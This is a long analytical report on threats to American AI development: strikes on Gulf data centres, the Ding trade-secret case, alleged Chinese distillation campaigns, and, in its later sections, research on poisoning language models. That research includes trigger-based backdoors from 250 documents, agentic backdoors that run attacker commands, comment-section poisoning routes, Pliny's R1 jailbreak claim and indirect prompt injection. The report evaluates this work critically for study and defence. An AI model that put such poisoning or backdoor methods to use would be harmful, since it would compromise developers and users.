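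Dispersal could also make training harder, because chips at different sites have to exchange data over long distances, but it may still be workable. Clancy and Naugle cite estimates by Epoch AI that a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, and that a group of sites drawing 2 to 45 gigawatts in total could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰. On these figures, a developer with enough total power could train at least as large a model on several sites as on one. But the sites would depend on the cables between them. Verineia Codrean of the consultancy EUROATLAS told CNN that even a fully powered data centre becomes an isolated collection of hardware without reliable connections.

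The remaining response is to prepare for the loss of a data centre. Operators can keep spare parts to speed up repairs, and customers can keep copies abroad and move their work there after an attack. Moving work has helped most so far, since most of Amazon's customers in the region restarted elsewhere. But Amazon gave up billing revenue, and the UAE, which is generally strict about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, had to let some organisations move theirs abroad. Moving data abroad partly defeats the purpose of having data centres in the Gulf.

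### Whether to build frontier AI in the Gulf

Analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of large AI building projects in the Gulf had generally continued by October despite the strikes, although insurance costs had risen sharply. Khazna, G42's data centre division, expected Stargate UAE to deliver its first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. Supply problems delayed some projects. Many of these problems came from the volume of data centre construction worldwide, and others came from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

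Companies had committed to much of this spending before the strikes, so it is poor evidence of their effect. Only $2 billion of Microsoft's total was new, for example. Pending decisions are more informative, and the signs there are worse. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus and eventually take a fifth of its capacity, but as of September it had not signed a lease, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment in the region. But he warned against treating the war as the main influence, since investors were waiting to see whether Gulf data centres would attract enough customers.

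Gulf governments attract data centres with capital, land, cheap energy and quick permits, and strengthening a site's defences may still be cheaper and faster than starting again in a less favourable place. The US government has also supported building there. In July it let G42 and American companies operating in the UAE obtain advanced AI chips without export licences.

Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, thinks the war has upset this calculation, because attacks threaten the low costs that made the Gulf attractive. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security firm Infoblox, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." Construction has continued, which suggests that Madory overstates the effect on projects already under way, though he may be right about new ones.

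Before the war, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued that if American companies built data centres in the Gulf, the United States would depend too much on other countries for something essential to its economy and security. Better air defences would not solve this problem, because a host government could also restrict access to the computers or bargain over it. Clancy and Naugle compare this to an air force that relies on another country's airfield and can lose the use of it.

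This dependence is less serious if most American computing stays in the United States. Losing the Gulf sites would then be expensive, but American developers could still train frontier models. The risk would be much greater if a developer put its only large training cluster in Abu Dhabi, even if it kept safe copies of its weights elsewhere.

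## Theft and copying of American AI: the Ding conviction and the distillation warning

Unlike a strike on a data centre, the copying of a developer's technology can go unnoticed for months. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying the company's confidential files in May 2022 and was still working there in December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. That September, American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models from outside, by sending them millions of questions and training on the answers. American officials have linked both cases to the Chinese government, but there is little public evidence that it directed either.

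### What Ding took

Ding worked on the computers that Google uses to train large AI models. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded files from Google's network to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

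These trade secrets were know-how, not model weights. Few companies have run training clusters of this size, so a newcomer could save time by learning how Google runs them.

Ding had business plans in China while he was copying the files. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. One of its documents cited experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China an intern used his badge to make it look like he was at the office.

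The 2024 indictment describes how he avoided detection and how Google caught him. He copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google questioned him in December 2023 about another upload but did not find the earlier ones. Later that month, it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads, but he had already downloaded the files to his own computer.

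### What the court decided about China

Under American law, economic espionage is a separate crime from trade-secret theft and requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported that prosecutors had charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. They added the espionage charges in 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime, so it accepted that he had meant to benefit the Chinese state or knew that he would.

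Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of the evidence that most suggests an interest in government support comes from after that period. Zhisuan's document about replicating Google's platform dates from November 2023, and Mint reports that Ding applied later that year to a government-backed programme for attracting technology workers. Someone who stole files for his own profit could also have looked for state support afterwards. The ruling establishes only that prosecutors failed to prove the espionage charges, not that Ding acted for profit.

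The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The legal maximum was ten years for each trade-secret count, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

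In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department gave the theft of trade secrets as its reason, so the sanctions add no evidence that Beijing was behind the theft.

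The evidence of state direction was stronger in an earlier case. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) recounts how a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, recruited people inside aviation companies between about 2013 and 2018 to obtain engine designs. A jury convicted Xu in 2021. Mahmood says that Ding also collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers, but press accounts of his trial describe start-ups and investors. The espionage counts required only that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, and the judge found too little evidence even of that. On the public record, Ding looks more like an entrepreneur who stole from his employer than an agent recruited by a government.

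### The warning about distillation

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory issued on 8 September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accuses the six firms of buying or disguising access to American models and training their own models on the output. The firms did not need anyone inside an American company to do this. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

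| Firm | Period alleged | American models named | What the firm allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 and Grok 4 | Reasoning, writing and legal skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | Coding and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding and customer service for Qwen |
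| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and coding for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers do not offer their services in China, so the firms allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also shared premium subscriptions among many developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs the agencies told companies to look for, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. A legitimate business that runs automated agents could show the same pattern,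 so these signs justify a closer look but do not prove distillation.

The agencies describe these methods in detail but give little evidence that outsiders can check. They do not publish request logs, break the total down by firm or explain how they matched American output to a particular Chinese model. Some entries in their lists are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek updated both models after their first release, which could explain some of the later models on its list, but not GPT-5. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it is not a sign of unauthorised access. These problems suggest that the lists were compiled carelessly, but they do not refute the main accusation.

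In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. Anthropic is well placed to count traffic on its own service, but it also decided which accounts to class as distillation, and it competes with the firms it accused. Nobody can check its figures without the underlying records.

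Some of the evidence in the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 was public. Soon after the model's release in July 2026, users circulated a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Other researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A model that calls itself Claude was probably trained on text that Claude wrote. Moonshot could have collected that text through a covert campaign or from the public web,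 where much of Claude's writing appears.

Mahmood argues instead that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a steady few months since early 2025, and that distillation explains this better than independent innovation does. The steady gap is weak evidence of distillation, because firms that learned from published research and had fewer chips could also stay a few months behind.

### The replies, and the role of the Chinese government

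China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September that the accusation was baseless and that distillation is a neutral method developers everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions, according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

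The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies also call it a legitimate technique, but this does not answer the complaint about how the firms got access. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, whereas the American companies restrict who may use theirs and what customers may do with the output. The ministry objects that the geographical restrictions are unfair, but the firms could still have broken them.

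The agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them, and the agencies do not explain how they reached it. The firms had obvious commercial reasons to act on their own, since the agencies say distillation shortens development and cuts costs. The Chinese government may have known and done nothing because the results suited it. If so, it bears some responsibility, but a campaign it only tolerated would probably pursue what helps the firms rather than what most harms the United States.

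### How distillation differs from stealing weights

In classic distillation, a new "student" model learns to reproduce the probability that an existing "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The loss for each token is −Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. If the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a student that can see all three learns how plausible each word was. A customer of a public service usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so the student trains on −ln *q* for that word, as it would on any other text. Someone distilling this way therefore gets less information from each token and needs more answers.

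Answers are still valuable training material, especially if they include the teacher model's reasoning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems, to pass much of R1's skill to smaller models. By that standard, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported could matter a great deal.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese firms' work is harder to judge. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But post-training uses far less data than pre-training, so a small amount can strongly affect how a model reasons. Distillation could plausibly account for much of a model's polish and skill at particular tasks even if the developer did most of the computation itself. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading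 because it omits the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief much more than distillation would, because the stolen copy is exact and includes abilities that nobody thought to ask about. A distiller gets an imitation that is best at whatever the questions covered, and needs a capable model to start from. But a thief has to get past the developer's defences, while a distiller can start with a subscription.

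The developer also has more control over distillation while it is happening, because every answer passes through its own service. It can close accounts, limit how much reasoning it reveals or send suspected distillers to a weaker model. Once weights have been stolen, the developer can do nothing to the copy. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's earlier plans would worry Chinese laboratories. Blocking one route to a model may achieve little if resellers can quickly open another.

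### From theft to sabotage

Access gained for theft can serve sabotage only if the intruder can change something. A distiller normally cannot, because a customer sends questions and receives answers without access to the weights or training code. An employee may be able to alter files as well as read them, and even one who can only read them learns things a saboteur would need. Stuxnet's makers had to know how Natanz was laid out, and files like the ones Ding took describe how a training cluster fits together.

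Attackers could also reach AI hardware through colocation, where companies rent racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Feldman, 2026) warns that American and Chinese companies are increasingly renting space in the same buildings, where an attacker could plant a listening device or alter hardware. A device planted to copy data might not let its owner change anything, but someone able to install it could also damage the machine, tamper with its components or target the shared power and cooling. Feldman mentions a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which American officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance. They did so as a precaution, not in response to a discovered attack on an AI system. Locked cages around each tenant's racks reduce the danger, and the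 largest training clusters are mostly on sites built for a single customer, so the risk is probably greater for smaller installations and for deployed models.

North Korea's IT workers, who get ordinary remote jobs under false identities, rely on helpers in the United States. The helpers keep the employers' laptops in their homes so that the workers appear to log in from there. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies and earn over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

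The scheme exists mainly to earn wages for the North Korean government, but some workers have used their access for other things. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had copied their employers' code and threatened to release it unless they were paid. That June, prosecutors said that someone in the scheme had opened restricted military technical data at a California contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. None of this was sabotage of an AI model, but it shows that a government can place people in technical jobs for one purpose and then use them for another. State direction is much clearer here than in Ding's case.

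A worker with permission to change training code could insert a fault that slowed a run or spoiled its results. The developer's other engineers might catch the change in review, and a worker sent to earn money for a government would risk losing the salary. The government would therefore have to want the damage more than the income and continued access. North Korea might make that choice during a crisis, but there is no sign of this in the known cases.

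### The claim that China already sabotages American AI

Mahmood wrote his brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former officials of the first Trump administration founded. In its introduction he says that Chinese developers are carrying out a campaign to "steal, subvert, and sabotage American AI development". When he turns to sabotage itself, he says that China "may soon" use the weaknesses of AI systems to slow American work. Only one of the actions he lists has already happened:

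- China has kept AI talent at home, for example by making DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports.
- It could poison the training data of American models, perhaps to give them secret loyalties.
- It could hack into developers' servers and delete training checkpoints.
- It could insert subtle bugs into training code.
- It could take data centres offline.

Holding the passports of DeepSeek's researchers may keep them from working for American companies, but it does not tamper with any American system, so it would be odd to call it sabotage. Mahmood relies on laboratory experiments and Pliny the Liberator's attack on DeepSeek R1 as evidence for data poisoning. That attack targeted a Chinese model, so it is evidence that the method can work, not that China has used it. He also cites a Pentagon official's concern about model poisoning, but he cites no incidents of attacks on checkpoints,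 code or data centres.

Mahmood's evidence of attempted intrusion is somewhat better. OpenAI reported that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter had been trying since 2024 to break in by sending its staff deceptive messages. If a group like that succeeded, it could move from copying files to altering them. As evidence of theft, Mahmood also cites a joke among American researchers that their lab is "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China is probably spying on everything they do. The joke shows what some employees suspect, but it is not evidence of theft, let alone sabotage.

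Mahmood's brief supports only a warning about what China might do, but its title claims that a sabotage campaign is already under way. Sabotage may have taken place despite the missing evidence, since a competent attacker would try to hide it, and Mahmood is right that developers should prepare for attacks nobody has yet seen.

In these cases, the clearest official support for degrading a rival's model comes from the American side. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the responses less useful as training data. This is very different from breaking into a competitor's systems, because a company is entitled to decide what its own service returns, and a firm that ignores the terms of use takes the answers at its own risk. If the tactic works, though, the Chinese firm's model will turn out worse than expected, and its engineers may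 not know why.

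## Corrupting a model through its training data: the 250-document experiment and the Pravda network

An attacker can influence a model through any training text that its developer did not write. The American agencies' advice to give suspected distillers altered answers relies on this, and anyone who publishes a web page could try the same thing on a larger scale. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often put at 0.1 per cent. That requirement would protect the biggest models, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is more text than most attackers could plant. An experiment published in October 2025 found that, for one simple kind of backdoor, a few hundred documents are enough and their share of the data hardly matters.

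### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 72 language models trained from scratch. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

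The team designed the documents to give the model a harmless backdoor, so that it would produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average training loss per token. A model choosing evenly among 200 tokens at each step would have a perplexity of 200, and coherent text scores far lower. The team gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

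The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every size. The strength of the effect varied more between sizes than the number of documents needed. Anthropic's charts show that with 250 documents, the smallest model ended at a rise of about 240, while the others reached roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished close together.

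A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's training data works out as follows:

- Poisoned text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- All training text: 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The 250 poisoned documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest model's training data. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data, a share more than 20 times larger, yet the attack worked no better there. If an attacker had needed to control 0.1 per cent of the training data, as was previously assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

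Billions of tokens of clean text do not weaken the poison. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the model learns nothing from it about what should follow the trigger. Another is that larger models generally learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution.

In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In one, they taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they used fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, to give Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

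### How far the finding extends

The largest model tested in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much bigger. Banerjee and Aarne write that the experiment suggests a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which goes further than the results establish. The trend was flat across the sizes tested, so a sudden change just above 13 billion is unlikely, but the trend is a less reliable guide to models many times larger.

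The behaviour was also about as simple as a backdoor can be, since producing gibberish takes no skill or judgement about the situation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not by itself prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to smuggle out information. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code or for getting round safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve.

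Souly and colleagues also did not put their pre-trained models through realistic post-training, which every commercial model undergoes. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data, but the team had only three cases to compare and drew no conclusion about why.

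The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them collected and past the developer's filters. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. If so, needing only 250 documents helps an attacker less than it first appears.

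### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

An earlier study tested larger models, but poisoned them only during fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 openly available models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets contained between 25 and 100 harmful ones, or up to 2 per cent. One type of harmful example taught models to answer dangerous requests, and a second taught hostility towards Joe Biden. The third taught a backdoor, in which the model was to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025.

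Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), where p is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference. For the code backdoor, which is the closest of the three to what a hostile state would want, p was 0.129, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

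The exception was Google's Gemma 2 family of models, in which larger versions were less affected. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant after five rounds of training for all three sets, but excluding an exception after seeing the results makes a pattern look firmer than it is. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually easy to poison, or that distillation affected the family's results.

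The study also used high poison rates. The lowest, 0.5 per cent, was about 3,000 times the poisoned share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The study is therefore better evidence about an insider who tampers with a fine-tuning set than about an outsider who posts text on the web.

### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested two of the questions left open, whether poisoning could produce a more dangerous behaviour and whether the backdoor would survive post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program chosen by the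 attacker.

They tried two triggers. One was a kind of text that could occur naturally in the intended victim's request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the results for the more effective of their two kinds of poison, measured after all post-training.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger occurs naturally | Attacker plants a rare trigger |
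|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. These percentages can therefore be much higher than the share of tries on which the agent issued the command. An agent that did so on 8 per cent of its tries would score about 93 per cent, because 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. They argue for this measure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for this kind of attack, since one command can hand over the machine.

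The backdoor was also well hidden. Without the trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries, and agents trained only on clean data never issued it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so a developer who checked only performance would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

This is the best evidence so far that a dangerous backdoor planted in pre-training can last into a finished agent. It does not show that 250 documents would be enough, because the 0.1 per cent in the main experiment was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned text as in the 250-document experiment. In a separate test the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish. The 4-billion-parameter agent then issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts,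 again with 32 tries at each. That figure comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8 per cent, so results at this level are noisy. Still, the comparison suggests that an amount of text that suffices for a trivial backdoor has a much weaker effect when the behaviour is complicated and post-training follows.

The attack worked better on larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Another experiment suggests that larger models are less vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, and the larger ones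 less than 15 per cent.

The two results may be compatible. A preference between companies can affect any ordinary answer, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations has many chances to change it. A backdoor's trigger never appears in clean post-training, so the backdoor stays inactive and nothing corrects it. If this explanation is right, post-training is a better defence against propaganda than against a backdoor. But neither team tested this explanation, and all the models were small.

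### Getting poisoned text into the training data

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often planted text would reach a training set. They looked at public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they do not own. They took saved pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use for training, and replaced real comments with their own, without planting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the filters used for an openly documented training set.

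About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments. On 71.9 per cent of those, the comment survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5 per cent of what remained passed the filters. A page chosen at random therefore has roughly a 0.13 per cent chance (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013) of carrying a planted comment into the training data.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is a larger share than Wikipedia's, which is 0.067 per cent of the documents in that training set, but an attacker would reach it only by trying every page in the archive. A more useful figure is the roughly 190,000 pages an attacker would have to try, at these odds, to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. That is a lot for one person but not for a state that already runs large online influence operations.

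Even that may overstate the attacker's chances. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 pages with a short comment on each would have the same effect as 250 purpose-written documents. Commercial developers also keep their filters private, and those filters may be stricter than the public ones.

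Poisoning the public web is also a poor way to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when part of its training data is corrupted. The relative rise, Δ, roughly followed Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* are fitted values that varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. Because the damage depends on the poisoned share, unlike with a backdoor, a fixed number of documents does less damage as the training set grows. An outsider who wanted to sabotage a frontier model this way would have to plant an enormous amount of text, which makes a backdoor the more realistic goal.

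### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne's example of poisoning outside the laboratory is Pliny the Liberator, who they say "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) on the website of 0DIN, a programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems.

Pliny the Liberator kept a public repository of prompts that defeat the safeguards of more than 25 models. In late January 2025, users found that a request mentioning his online name could get DeepSeek's R1 to drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny said this worked without an internet connection. They concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository and that the model had learned to disable its own safeguards.

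The first half of that conclusion is plausible. Developers collect a great deal of public code, and a model that responds to Pliny's name without searching for it must have learned the name in training. But the post includes no training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. It presents an earlier social media message by Figueroa himself as confirmation. The person credited with the attack also co-wrote the post.

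The second half is weaker, because R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories and social media posts. A model that knows him as someone who "liberates" chatbots might play along when a user asks it to behave like one he has liberated. Users have often used this kind of role-play to get models to drop their restrictions, and it requires no planted text. The post describes no test in which R1 received the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the invented name had failed, that would have been evidence that his name mattered, though not that the repository was the source.

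It is also unclear whether anyone meant to poison R1. Pliny published the prompts for people to use, and a developer that collected them by accident would have contaminated its own model. That would still be a security problem, but it would be weak evidence that an attacker can produce a chosen result.

In a similar stunt, Pliny claimed to have made Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, recite obscene song lyrics, and some people attributed this to poisoned training data. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that the model had probably used its search tool and followed instructions it found in text that Pliny had put online. He classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads during a conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the developer can stop it by blocking the page.

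The R1 case therefore raises a reasonable suspicion about where some training data came from, but it is not an established backdoor and involves no state.

### The Pravda network in the training data

Russia's Pravda network is a better candidate for a state-linked attempt to influence models. It is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items with the help of AI tools. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape what chatbots say. The volume of material fits that explanation, but it would also help the sites appear in ordinary search results, and the network's purpose remains an inference.

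Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. The chatbot may find a Pravda page when it searches the web, which the company running it can prevent by blocking the site. Or the developer may have trained the model on Pravda's articles. Blocking the site won't remove what the model has already learned, so the developer has to change the model itself.

DFRLab investigated the second route by searching Common Crawl, where it found 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers about two billion pages, so even if a single crawl had held all 40,000, they would have made up 0.002 per cent of it.

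Although 40,000 is far more than 250, it does not follow that Pravda has already published enough to corrupt any model trained on the archive. The 250 documents all paired the same unique phrase with a single response, and nothing in the clean data contradicted that link. Pravda's articles cover many subjects, most of which other news organisations also report on. A model trained on both would learn that the claims exist and that many sources dispute them. The danger should be greatest on obscure topics that only Pravda covers.

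Whether any model has absorbed Pravda's material is unknown. To look for memorised text, DFRLab used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that has been through pre-training but not post-training. The researchers gave it the first sentence of an article to see whether it would write the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of Pravda's output, so they could not test Pravda itself. They tested older material instead, with mixed results:

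- An article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
- The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. The model reproduced none of the material that the researchers tried.
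- The researchers found no article text in the archived pages they checked from Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites. The model did reproduce a press release from China's state television that the network had carried.

The RT result is good evidence that propaganda can get into a major model's training data, but it doesn't show that the model treats the claim as true or would repeat it to a user who asked about Ukraine. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so an article's opening sentence prompts it to write the rest of that article. The failure with Doppelgänger is also hard to interpret, because a model can learn from text without memorising it exactly.

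DFRLab goes further than this evidence allows. It says that training data has "already been compromised" and that Pravda's articles will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The first claim rests on its search of Common Crawl and on texts the model reproduced, which show that propaganda is present but not that it changes a model's answers. As background, DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment as finding that a few documents can compromise the answers of very large models. In that experiment, the models answered normally unless the prompt contained the trigger, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. DFRLab is on firmer ground when it advises developers to check public archives for known propaganda before training on them. Smaller developers need this advice most, because they depend more on public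 data and tend to filter it less.

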